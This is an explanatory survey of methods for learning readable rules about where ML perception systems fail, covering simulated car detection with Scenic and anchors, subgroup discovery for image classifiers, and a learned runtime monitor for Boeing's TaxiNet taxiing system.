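The first tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so it avoids problems with base rates and the source of its examples. Its accuracy in the real world depends on the model. The tree also does not describe the agent's weaknesses, because the risk calculation assumes that the agent takes the safest available actions from then on. A state can count as safe even if the agent, without its shield, often crashes from there.

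For a highway with three lanes and variable speed, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries. A single tree representing it has 555 nodes, and the tree that only sorts states by risk has 57. Users often have to supply helpful conditions, such as the distance to the nearest car. Rieder and colleagues measure how explainable a shield is by the size of its tree, and have not yet tested whether people understand the trees.

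## Car detection in simulated traffic: rules for success and rules for failure

A simulator renders each camera image from a readable description of the scene, including the position, model and color of every car. Testers can use this description as features without looking inside the network that processes the image. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues did this in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach* (2019) for SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around the cars in an image. They looked for rules describing where the detector works and where it fails. The test images and the 10,000 training images all came from the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

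### From a program to labeled images

The researchers described their scenes in Scenic, a programming language made for this purpose. The original paper, *Scenic* (2018), defines the meaning of a program as a probability distribution over scenes, so one program can generate any number of examples. In scenario 1, a car juts out over a striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway. The program amounts to four instructions:

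- Pick a time between 6:00 and 18:00.
- Put the car with the camera at a fixed point on the game's map.
- Put the other car at a random point along the visible edge of the island, turned by up to 90° either way.
- Reject the scene unless the other car is fully in view, in the right half of the image and 5 to 20 m away.

The program does not specify weather, car model or color, so Scenic picks these at random, with 14 kinds of weather and 14 car models available. The game then renders the image and supplies the true bounding box for each car. Scenario 2 has two cars at a T-junction, one partly hiding the other. Scenario 3 has three cars merging in front of a rising sun. Scenario 4 has four cars, two of which stray from their lanes.

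A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Each image then gets an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct boxes / (2 × correct boxes + false boxes + missed cars)

Kim and colleagues labeled an image "correct" if its score was above 0.8. The effect of this threshold depends on the number of cars.

| Cars in the scene | F1 if the detector misses one car | F1 if it finds every car but adds a false box |
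|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

With four cars, the detector can miss one completely and the image still counts as correct. This may partly explain why scenario 4 has an error rate of only 10.4%, compared with 28% to 38% in the other scenarios. The rules for scenario 4 therefore give little information about single missed cars, even if the missed car is the one swerving into the lane ahead.

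Scenic is still in use. Researchers have used it to build a runtime monitor for a taxiing aircraft, and *ScenicRules* used language models to turn descriptions of collisions into Scenic programs. Most of these programs were nearly correct, but small errors remained, especially in complicated spatial relations and behaviors.

### Anchors and the stand-in model

For each scenario, the researchers generated 950 images for learning rules and another 950 for testing them. They learned some rules with decision trees and others with the method from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). An anchor explains a single prediction with a condition that the input meets. When that condition holds, the model almost always gives the same output, whatever the values of the other features.

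Suppose a model predicts an error for a scene with a bus 7 m away in the rain at noon. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and tries adding each of these facts as a condition. To test "the car is a bus", it keeps the bus, varies everything else at random and counts how often the model still predicts an error. It draws most of its samples for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, then keeps the best few and tries adding another condition to each. Once some rules reach the required precision with high statistical confidence, it picks the one with the greatest coverage, meaning the share of all random variations that match the rule.

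Anchors are usually precise but narrow. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of 95% on three tabular datasets of personal and financial data. Average precision on test data was between 93% and 99.7%, but the average anchor covered only 1% to 29% of cases. They warn that predictions of very rare classes may need especially specific anchors, and failures of a well-trained detector are often very rare.

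The algorithm needs many predictions, and each prediction from SqueezeDet would require rendering a new image. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to predict from the scene's features whether the detector would be correct, and fitted the anchors to the forest. The guarantee of high precision therefore applies to the forest rather than to SqueezeDet. If an anchor for failure has 95% precision on the forest, and the forest agrees with the detector on 70% of the matching images, the detector's error rate on those images could be between 65% and 75%.

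The forest's overall accuracy would not show whether it captures the detector's failures, since a stand-in that always predicted "correct" would agree with the detector on 89.6% of images in scenario 4. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a related problem, where a simpler model could closely match a neural network's outputs and still lack the improvements that made the network better than simple models.

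The standard anchor software can add errors of its own. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a study of anchors for text, showed that it sometimes includes a word in a rule even though the model ignores that word. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) proposes learning rules directly from recorded data instead. Such rules describe the distribution the data came from, whereas anchors describe artificial variations of one case.

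### Putting the rules back into the program

Kim and colleagues could test their failure rules on the detector because they could add rules about scene features to the Scenic program as constraints. The best failure rule for scenario 1 requires the other car to be a "Pranger", one of the game's 14 models, within 8.84 m and with an x coordinate of at most −200.76. When the researchers added these conditions to the program and generated 500 new images, the detector failed on 87.2% of them.

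They evaluated the success rules on the 950 test images instead. The table shows the best rule of each kind.

| Scenario | Correct, all images | Correct, success rule | Errors, all images | Errors, failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.3% | 89.4% | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| 2 | 72.3% | 82.3% | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| 3 | 61.7% | 79.4% | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 89.6% | 96.2% | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The figures for the failure rules are more trustworthy than those for the success rules, because the researchers chose the failure rules before anyone had seen the 500 images. They chose each success rule for its precision on held-out test images, so the published figures for the success rules are slightly too high if they come from those same images.

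Testing on new images can also show that a rule is useless. The researchers learned some rules with the help of on/off patterns of neurons in SqueezeDet that tended to accompany correct or incorrect detections. This approach produced the best success rule in every scenario. The patterns for failures were much weaker, and one of the resulting failure rules for scenario 4 produced errors in 9.9% of new images, slightly fewer than the program produced without any rule.

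Scenario 2 had the weakest failure rule. Kim and colleagues suspect that anchors performed poorly there because of pedestrians. The game added pedestrians near the camera although the program contained none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The game provided no way to remove the pedestrians or record them as features, so the rules could not include them.

*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA, a simulator built for driving research, can also behave differently when given the same settings twice, and that it does not record how many pedestrians it actually placed in a scene. The researchers had hoped that CARLA would give them more control.

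In scenario 2, both the success rule and the failure rule require a time of 7:30 or later and any weather except "neutral". The success rule requires the first car to be at least 11.3 m away, while the failure rule requires it to be closer than that. The success rule also lists eight car models. The time and weather conditions therefore do not separate successes from failures, but someone who saw only the failure rule could easily misread it and conclude that the detector has trouble later in the day.

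### Rules that produce failures but describe few of them

The researchers' failure rules had very low recall on the ordinary test images, and in some cases zero, even though the 87.2% failure rate in scenario 1 suggests that they had found the detector's main weakness there.

These results are compatible because the program generates the new images to match the rule. It can draw 500 images from a tiny part of the scenario as easily as from half of it, so the failure rate among them does not depend on the size of that part, although recall does.

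We can calculate how small some of these regions are from the published ranges. Kim and colleagues state that their programs used only uniform distributions, so each of the 14 car models and 14 kinds of weather should be equally likely.

| Scenario | Conditions counted | Largest share of images that can match | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one car model | 7% | 18% |
| 3 | one kind of weather, 2 of 12 hours, a limit on one car's red value | 0.4% | 1% |
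| 4 | three car models, three color ranges | 1 in 178,000 | 0.003% |

The true values for scenarios 1 and 3 are even lower, because their rules also include conditions on distance, position or heading. The paper also lists a "feature space coverage" of 69% to 96% for the best failure rules, but these percentages cannot be the share of images that match the rules.

In scenario 4, the only one of the 950 training images expected to match the rule is the one that the anchor was built to explain. The support for the rule therefore came almost entirely from the forest's predictions for scenes that had not been rendered. The detector failed on 57.3% of the new images, which is far short of the 95% precision that Ribeiro and colleagues required of anchors but more than five times the base rate. This suggests that at least part of the rule matters, though perhaps only one or two of its six conditions.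 Testers could find out which by removing one condition at a time and generating new images. If the error rate stayed high without the color ranges, they could drop those ranges, making the rule easier to read and letting it match about 65 times as many scenes.

The success rules are much broader. Judging from their published F1 scores, which here combine a rule's precision and recall, the best ones matched about 37%, 60%, 8% and 65% of the correctly handled images in scenarios 1 to 4. Successes are common, so a learner has many examples to generalize from, and even a very broad rule can have high precision. A rule that matches every image in scenario 4 is right 89.6% of the time. Failures are fewer and may have several unrelated causes, each limited to a small range of conditions.

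An operating limit that excluded the conditions in scenario 4's failure rule would remove about one image in 178,000 and leave the error rate practically unchanged. A success rule, like an ODD, describes where the system works, but the detector still fails on 10.6% of the images that match the success rule for scenario 1. Engineers could use that rule as a first draft of an operating limit, but it would need far better precision, measured in realistic traffic, before anyone relied on it.

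### A coordinate that stands for distance

The success rule for scenario 1 has one condition, "x coordinate ≥ −198.1". This is a position on the game's map, so readers need to know where the camera is to interpret it. The program puts the camera at x = −209.091, so the rule requires the other car to be at least 11 m away along the x axis. Kim and colleagues explain that, at this spot, this means a distance of more than 11 m.

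The equivalence depends on the fixed camera and the position of the traffic island. If the camera faced the other way, cars farther ahead would have lower x coordinates, and the same rule would select none of them. On another road, the rule might match every car or no car, despite its precision of 89.4% in scenario 1.

The researchers had anticipated part of this problem and added the distance between the cars as a feature, but the learned rule still used the coordinate. When two features rise and fall together, chance variation in the data can determine which one ends up in the rule, and more images from the same program will not show which one the detector responds to. Testers could leave out raw map coordinates, or move the camera to many places so that the coordinates no longer track distance.

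*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) addresses this problem with the statistics of designed experiments. The method varies each factor of a scene according to a balanced plan, then compares the variation in the model's error between the factor's settings with the variation within each setting. In tests with planted weaknesses, the method identified a reliance on an object's horizontal position and a lack of training on most orientations.

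Even this method needs a generator that can change one factor at a time. When Sarkar used a generator in which changing an object's style also changed its size, style appeared to matter more and size less than they really did. The method also tests each factor separately, so it could miss a weakness that appears only when two factors combine, such as when a particular model is close to the camera. Sarkar tested it on simple computer-drawn images rather than photographs.

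### From simulated images to real ones

Kim and colleagues did not test their rules on photographs. Two years later, *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool that finds real images matching a Scenic program, so that testers can check whether a simulated failure also occurs on them. The team tried it on 700 street images and five scenarios. It found every match that three human searchers had agreed on, plus some they had missed, but one scenario had no match. The team did not run a detector on the images.

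The 2019 failure rules would be hard to check this way. The labels in that image collection give each object's position, heading and type, but not its model or color, and the tool ignores any feature that the labels lack. A search for a Pranger within 8.84 m would therefore return any car within that distance.

*3DB* (2021) provides some more direct evidence. It recreated simulated scenes with real objects in a room and photographed them. In 85% of cases, an image classifier was either right on both the simulated image and the photograph or wrong on both. This is encouraging for simple scenes with household objects, but a street has far more details that a simulator can get wrong.

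Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from real images on which a network had failed. In one task, the network estimated the direction of a driver's head. They used a genetic search to find simulator settings that produced similar images, some of which the network got wrong and some right, and a rule learner to describe the difference in terms of those settings. When they used the rules to generate extra training images, the networks' accuracy rose by up to 18 percentage points.

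Recent results on transfer are mixed. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on stop signs in CARLA. Fog and a low sun hurt detection most, and recordings from a test vehicle agreed qualitatively with the simulated results. Detection also got worse with distance, whereas SqueezeDet did worse on close cars in scenario 1. These two findings do not contradict each other, since they concern different objects and detectors, but it would be risky to turn either into a general rule about distance.

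Weather conditions in a rule deserve particular suspicion. *S2R-Bench* (2025), a collection of real driving data with sensor faults, argues that purely simulated tests don't match real outcomes in extreme weather. Engineers in a study of several companies, *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), described lighting, shadows and sensor behavior as costly or difficult to reproduce. They thought a simulator could be good enough for testing a car's planning but not its perception.

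Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) surveyed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They found that simulation can mislead testers by producing failures that never occur in reality or by missing failures that do. If a rule is learned in simulation, false failures lower its precision on real images, and missed failures lower its completeness. Checking real images that match the rule can reveal only the false failures, because the missed ones are in images that don't match it.

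Even agreement between real and simulated results may be misleading. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real street images with synthetic versions of the same scenes. For each image, they searched for a small change that shifts the network's output, to indicate which parts of the image the output depends on. Across ten image generators and three driving networks, similar outputs were at best a weak and inconsistent sign that the network relied on the same parts of both images. A failure rule from simulation could therefore hold on a sample of real images even though the real failures have a different cause, and engineers who fixed the cause they saw in simulation might not fix the real failures.

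## Image recognition: searching for subgroups with high error rates

A simulator can list the car models, positions and colors in each image, but photographs don't come with such a list. Testers who want failure rules for an image recognition system therefore have to label their test images first, for example with the weather and time of day. Subgroup discovery can then search these labels for groups of images on which the system makes unusually many errors. Machine-learning researchers often call such a group a slice or a blindspot.

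### From general groups to specific ones

A subgroup search needs a description language, which fixes the form a rule can take. Usually a rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "weather = fog and time = night". The search starts from the group of all images and narrows it by adding conditions.

*Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) calls beam search arguably the most common way to do this. Like the algorithm behind anchors, it keeps the best few groups, say five, after each round and tries adding another condition to each, up to a maximum number of conditions. This is fast, but it can miss a combination of conditions that look harmless separately. If errors are common only in fog at night, "fog" and "night" may both rank below the best five.

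An exhaustive search avoids this problem but has many more groups to check. As *HiBug2* (2025) points out, adding a condition never makes a group larger, although its error rate may go up or down. The search can therefore skip all more specific versions of a group that is already too small to be of interest. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) combines this size limit with similar limits on errors and scores, which makes it feasible to search all combinations even in large data sets. Google's *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) spreads the work over many machines and finds most of the weak groups after inspecting a small part of the search space.

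The groups can overlap, unlike the leaves of a decision tree. An image taken in fog at night belongs to "fog", "night" and "fog at night", so the search needs a score to determine which of these to report.

### Fog or fog at night

A popular score is weighted relative accuracy, which *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) defines as a product of two factors. For errors, it is

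score = group's share of all images × (group's error rate − overall error rate)

Suppose a system makes errors on 5% of 10,000 test images.

| Group | Images | Errors | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 0 |
| Fog | 400 | 60 | 15% | 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004 |
| Fog at night | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.004 × 0.45 = 0.0018 |

Multiplying a score by 10,000 gives the number of errors beyond what the overall error rate would produce. Fog accounts for 40 extra errors and fog at night for 18, so fog ranks higher.

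An engineer who wants to reduce the total number of errors should start with fog, because even the 360 fog images not taken at night contain 40 errors, a rate of 11%. But an engineer who has to set operating limits needs to know about fog at night, because a system that is wrong half the time may be unacceptable however rare the condition is. The score also depends on the group's share of the test images. In a harbor with frequent night fog, that condition could account for most of the errors.

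Slice Finder, the tool presented in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018), leaves this choice to the user. It compares a group's average loss with that of all other images and divides the difference by a typical standard deviation. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this "effect size" is about 0.36 for fog and 1.17 for fog at night. Slice Finder drops a group if a group defined by fewer of the same conditions already qualifies, so with a minimum effect size of 0.3 it would report fog and drop fog at night. Raising the minimum to 0.5 would make it report fog at night instead, provided night alone falls short. A user who never moves the slider that sets the minimum may see only one of the two groups.

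### Groups that look weak by chance

Ten features with four values each give 40 groups with one condition, 45 × 16 = 720 with two, and 120 × 64 = 7,680 with three, for a total of 8,440. Even if the system were equally good on all of them, about 420 would pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance, and many of the rules describing those 420 would sound plausible.

The strictest common remedy divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each group is tested at a level of about 0.0006%. This makes weak groups harder to detect, especially small ones. A group of 40 images needs 5 errors to count as weak at the 5% level, but 11 at the stricter level. If the system's true error rate on such a group is 20%, four times the average, the group has a 92% chance of reaching 5 errors but only a 16% chance of reaching 11.

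Testers can instead limit the expected share of false groups among those they report. Slice Finder does something close to this with alpha-investing, which gives the search a budget of risk. Each test draws on the budget, and each discovery partly refills it. This finds more of the real weaknesses, but some of the reported groups will be false, and the method doesn't show which ones.

Testers can also search one half of the images and test only the best 20 groups on the other half. Each group then has to pass at the 0.25% level, which is much easier than 0.0006%, but each half has only about 20 of the 40 images of fog at night. Testers can also search fewer groups by combining at most two conditions. This leaves 760 groups, about 38 of which would pass at the 5% level by chance, but they can no longer describe a weakness that needs three conditions.

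*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of evidence. A model that processes both images and text scores how well each object fits a description, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The method accepts the description only if errors become more frequent as the fit gets closer. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the error rate showed no consistent trend. The main version looks for the steepest rise among many overlapping ranges of scores, which makes it more likely to find one by chance. However, a version based on rank correlation did about equally well and remained stable after a standard correction for multiple tests.

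### Labeling photographs automatically

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) started from features that safety experts might use in an ODD. For pedestrians, these include age, gender, skin color, clothing color, blur and occlusion. Few image collections have such labels, and adding them by hand is expensive, so the researchers used CLIP, a model trained on images and text. CLIP converts images and texts into lists of numbers, and an image and a text that describes it get similar lists. To label a photo, the method compares its list with the lists for texts describing each possible value of a feature, then picks the value with the closest match.

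SliceLine then searches the table of labels and errors for weak groups with one or two conditions. It scores each group by

0.95 × (group's error rate − overall rate) / overall rate − 0.05 × (images outside the group / images inside it)

In the fog example, this gives 0.7 for fog and −3.9 for fog at night. But the search would discard fog at night before scoring it, because the default settings require a group to contain at least 1% of the data. This minimum protects against chance findings but also hides rare conditions.

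Wrong labels distort the measured error rates. Suppose a classifier fails on 50% of images with a hat and 3% of images without one, and CLIP labels 1,000 images "hat" when only 600 of them show one. The classifier makes about 300 errors on the 600 real hats and 12 on the other 400 images, so the measured error rate for "hat" is about 31%, well below the true 50%.

Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the true rate from how often the labels are right:

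corrected rate = (h × q − n × (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

Here h and n are the error rates on images labeled "hat" and "no hat", and p and q are the shares of those two labels that are correct. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.99, the observed rates are h = 31.2% and n = 3.47%, and the formula gives the true error rate on images with hats, 50%.

People checked 60 images for each label to estimate p and q for the driving data. This is enough when the labels are good, but the correction becomes unstable when p + q is close to 1. Images labeled "hat" are then hardly more likely to show a hat than images labeled "no hat", and the method discards such groups. In one driving data set, BDD100k, the label "blurry" was right for 71% of the checked pedestrians and "not blurry" for 48%, so the divisor, p + q − 1, is 0.19. With samples of 60, chance could put it anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.36, so a corrected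 error rate for blurry pedestrians would be very uncertain.

The formula also assumes that the tested system fails equally often on correctly and incorrectly labeled images. Darkness could break this assumption by causing CLIP to mislabel a pedestrian's clothing and a detector to miss the same pedestrian. The researchers found that the assumption does not always hold. They derived extra terms to account for this but left them out of the search because estimating them would take too much human work.

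### Hats and pedestrians

The researchers first tried the method on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photos of celebrities. People had already labeled these photos, so the researchers could check the results. The classifier had to recognize that each photo shows a person, which it did 94.4% of the time. The table gives its error rates on five of the seven top-ranked groups.

| Group | With CLIP's labels | After correction | With human labels |
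|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

Across all seven groups, the uncorrected rates were too low by 16 percentage points on average. The corrected rates were off by 10 points on average and too high for six of the seven. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it. This is reasonable for a first warning, but 69% would be a poor estimate in a safety case when the true figure is 51%.

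The correction also improved the choice of groups. Without it, the top-ranked group was people with a hat and pale skin, a feature that CLIP labels badly. The corrected search discarded that group as invalid. The final list merged the results of both searches and contained the six groups that ranked highest with human labels.

Every group in the top seven includes a hat, so an engineer who reads all seven rules learns about only one weakness. The second condition sometimes matters, as the 69% for women suggests, but "not bald" excludes hardly anyone. The weakness may come partly from the classifier's training labels. The classifier often labeled these photos "artifact", probably because it based its prediction on the hat, and some images of people in its training data are labeled by an object they are holding or wearing.

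For driving, the researchers tested three systems on pedestrians and counted an error when the predicted region overlapped too little with the real pedestrian. A detector tested on BDD100k failed on 5.7% of pedestrians overall. Of the top five groups, the largest contained 34% of the pedestrians and had a corrected error rate of 12.6%, while the worst contained 14% and had a rate of 22.1%. Their weighted relative accuracies are almost the same, at 0.024 and 0.023, so an engineer would have no reason to prefer either group based on this score. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, a second system had an error rate of 1.5% overall and 10.5% in the worst group. On railway images, a third system had a corrected rate of 100% for one group, but this figure should be treated with caution because the correction often overshot on CelebA.

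Occlusion, skin color and clothing color appeared repeatedly in the rules for the two road data sets, and age appeared repeatedly in the rules for the railway data set. Although the features come from work on operational design domains (ODDs), most of these rules can't become operating limits, because an operator can keep a car off the road in fog but can't keep it away from pedestrians with dark skin or dark clothes. The developers have to fix these weaknesses, for instance by collecting more images of the people affected.

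The rules also leave out pedestrians who appear small in the image. The researchers removed them because their labels were unreliable, their size would have dominated the search, and distant pedestrians seemed less relevant to safety. The last reason is questionable for trains, which have much longer stopping distances than cars.

### Generating the missing combinations

Searching existing photos can't reveal a weakness in conditions that the photos don't show. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues therefore generate their own. Their method, PromptAttack, creates a text description of each group, such as a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. The image generator Stable Diffusion produces 16 pictures from each description, and the classifier under test labels them.

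Five features (viewpoint, size, color, weather and background) gave 18,720 combinations. To reduce this number, the researchers used combinatorial testing, which is easiest to see in a smaller case. If a car can be red or blue, the weather clear or foggy, and the time day or night, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values:

- red, clear, day
- red, foggy, night
- blue, clear, night
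- blue, foggy, day

A weakness that depends on any two of these values will show up in at least one test, but the tests can miss one that depends on all three, such as errors on blue cars in fog at night. Metzen and colleagues covered every combination of three values with 1,230 groups instead of 18,720.

One classifier consistently recognized a minivan when only one feature changed, but when all the changes were combined, it labeled 300 of 1,000 pictures as snowplows. The researchers suggest that snowplows are more often orange and photographed in snow, and that the view from behind doesn't show that the plow is missing. A beam search that started with single conditions could easily have discarded each of them and missed the combination.

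To check that the generator follows its instructions, the researchers asked it for cars in 100 combinations of color, background and type. CLIP recognized the requested combination in about 89% of the pictures. When they asked only for "a car", some combinations almost never appeared.

The error rates on generated pictures may still differ greatly from those on photographs. The classifier ConvNeXt-B mistook 1% of the generated orange minivans for snowplows, but 6 of 16 real photos that matched the description. Sixteen photos are too few for a good estimate, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The generator can also draw the wrong object, in which case a correct answer from the classifier is counted as an error. As with the images generated from Scenic programs, the error rate doesn't show how common the group is, so the group's share in weighted relative accuracy has to come from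 another source.

### Counting the groups that a search misses

If researchers create a system's weak subgroups themselves, they can measure what share of them a search finds. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) includes 1,235 test cases built from photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, a subgroup is rare in the training data or has many wrong labels. In others, the correct answer is linked to an irrelevant feature that the model might learn to rely on.

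Domino, the method Eyuboglu and colleagues propose, doesn't need descriptive labels. It groups images that have similar CLIP representations, correct answers and predictions, then picks the phrase that best fits each group. Domino found 36% of the planted groups, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. In tests on photos, its first choice of phrase named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security. That concern is fair, since Domino missed almost two thirds of the planted groups.

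Clusters like Domino's can also exaggerate an error rate. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors could return only the other 10%, which would suggest that the model always fails on such images. A rule avoids this because it has to include every image that matches its conditions. On CelebA, Gannamaneni and colleagues found that Domino's top group contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, which made it too broad to point to a particular cause.

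Newer methods try to make clusters easier to interpret. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) removes the average representation of the main object so that images cluster by their surroundings. It then has a model describe each cluster in five words. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks clusters by how consistent their wrong predictions are, because some clusters reflect noise instead of a systematic weakness.

Plumb and colleagues planted between one and three weaknesses in models trained to detect a square in simple computer-drawn images. They mislabeled the training images in each weak group and confirmed that the model then failed on almost all such images and almost no others. This let them count false discoveries as well as missed groups. They counted a weakness as found if a method's clusters covered at least 80% of the affected images, including only clusters in which at least 80% of images belonged to that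 weakness. For photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Weaknesses found, drawn images | False discoveries, drawn images | Weaknesses found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even with the easier criterion, the best method missed more than half of the weaknesses in photographs. The methods generally did worse when a model had several weaknesses or when a weakness was more specific, and they often merged separate weaknesses into one cluster. Real systems probably have many weaknesses, some very specific, so these results may be optimistic. Natural weaknesses could also be easier or harder to find than ones planted with wrong labels. Plumb and colleagues note that fixing one weakness often makes others worse, so missed weaknesses matter even to engineers who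 only want to fix the ones they know about.

Later methods have improved on Domino. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search directly for groups of images that lie close together and have many errors. For each planted weakness, they checked the ten images that each method ranked highest. With their method, 47% to 61% of these images were examples of the weakness, depending on its type, compared with 36% to 53% with Domino. They point out that researchers can only plant groups that existing labels describe, so these benchmarks provide little evidence about weaknesses outside those labels.

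The benchmark in *GH-ESD* is built from real errors instead. Three experts studied the mistakes of several detection and segmentation models and defined 42 weak groups, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. On this benchmark, 102 descriptions written by language models covered 90% of the experts' groups, and 74% of the descriptions were relevant. HiBug2, which combines simple labels, produced 3,666 groups that covered 71% of the experts' groups, but only 36% of those it produced were relevant. One reason for the difference is that a list of labels such as "bicycle" and "occluded" cannot express that a person is in front of the bicycle, or that a dumpster looks like a truck.

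The 90% counts only groups that the experts had noticed, so it doesn't estimate what share of all failure groups was found. The benchmark removes every other error by replacing the models' predictions with the correct answers for all objects outside those groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro both helped write the descriptions and judged whether they matched the experts' groups, which may have biased the results in favor of its own wording. The descriptions were still useful for repair. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by a person, its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images.

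## Aircraft taxiing: a learned rule that switches the system off

Developers can respond to a failure rule by retraining the system or by switching it off whenever the rule applies. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing films the runway ahead, and a neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centerline. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The researchers learned a decision tree that predicts when the aircraft will stray from the centerline and switches to manual control in those cases.

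### Earlier tests of TaxiNet

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues had already tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, 2020). Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. In most tests the aircraft could start up to 8 m away, so a run passed if it came within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and stayed there for the rest of the 30-second run. Only 55.2% of over 4,000 random runs passed, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway.

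The researchers plotted the results against each setting to look for causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and at an intersection with another runway, where the markings were hard to see. Surprisingly, it also did badly from 2 to 3 pm under a cloudless sky, even though the images were bright and clear. The aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, and when the researchers turned off shadows in X-Plane and repeated the test, the irregular afternoon results disappeared. This test is stronger evidence of a cause than a rule about the time of day, which would only show that failures are more common in the afternoon.

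They also replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and reran the failures. Every run then passed, so the errors came from the network, not the controller.

### From simulations to labeled segments

Torfah and colleagues automated the step from test results to a rule with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for testing systems with learned components. A Scenic program picks the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading at random, and X-Plane simulates the run. The researchers used 500 simulations and loosened the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 m. Three steps turn the runs into training examples:

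1. Keep only observable features. The simulator knows everything about a run, but a monitor can use only what the aircraft can reliably measure in operation. Torfah and colleagues consider weather and time of day suitable, but suggest leaving out the camera images and the network's estimates, which may be unreliable.
2. Cut each run into segments, which are short stretches of consecutive time steps. This keeps the monitor from depending too much on how a run began or on events that no longer matter.
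3. Label each segment by what happens later. The monitor has to leave enough time for a response, so the label skips a number of steps called the prediction horizon, here 5. A segment is safe if the aircraft meets the requirement in at least 8 of the 10 steps after the horizon.

Suppose a segment covers steps 11 to 20. Its label skips steps 21 to 25 and depends on steps 26 to 35. If the aircraft violates the requirement only in steps 30 and 31, the segment is labeled safe, because the rule allows brief deviations. If the violation lasts from step 30 to step 35, the segment is labeled unsafe, and a monitor that raises an alarm at step 20 gives the pilot at least five steps to take over.

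A learning algorithm then fits a decision tree to the labeled segments. The tree may misclassify some of them, because two segments with the same feature values can have different labels.

### Why the tree prefers false alarms

If the monitor misses a danger, the aircraft may leave the runway. A false alarm makes a person steer for a while unnecessarily. Torfah and colleagues therefore weighted the two kinds of error so that the tree errs toward false alarms rather than missed dangers.

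Suppose a leaf contains 100 segments, 20 of them unsafe. If all errors count equally, the leaf should not raise an alarm, because that causes 20 errors instead of 80. If a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, staying silent costs 5 × 20 = 100 and raising an alarm costs 80, so the leaf should raise one. In general, if a miss counts w times as much, a leaf should raise an alarm when its share of unsafe segments is above

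1 / (1 + w)

With w = 5, this threshold is about 17%.

As intended, the weighting made the monitors miss fewer cases in which the aircraft left the runway, though they raised more false alarms. This trade-off has a limit because, as the researchers note, people tend to disregard a monitor that raises too many alarms.

### Shadows and skid marks

The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. This fits the earlier finding about shadows. No feature recorded whether a shadow was visible, so time and clouds served as a substitute, as a map coordinate did for distance in the car detection rules. On a runway that points in another direction, the shadow would appear in the images at different times, so the rule might fail there.

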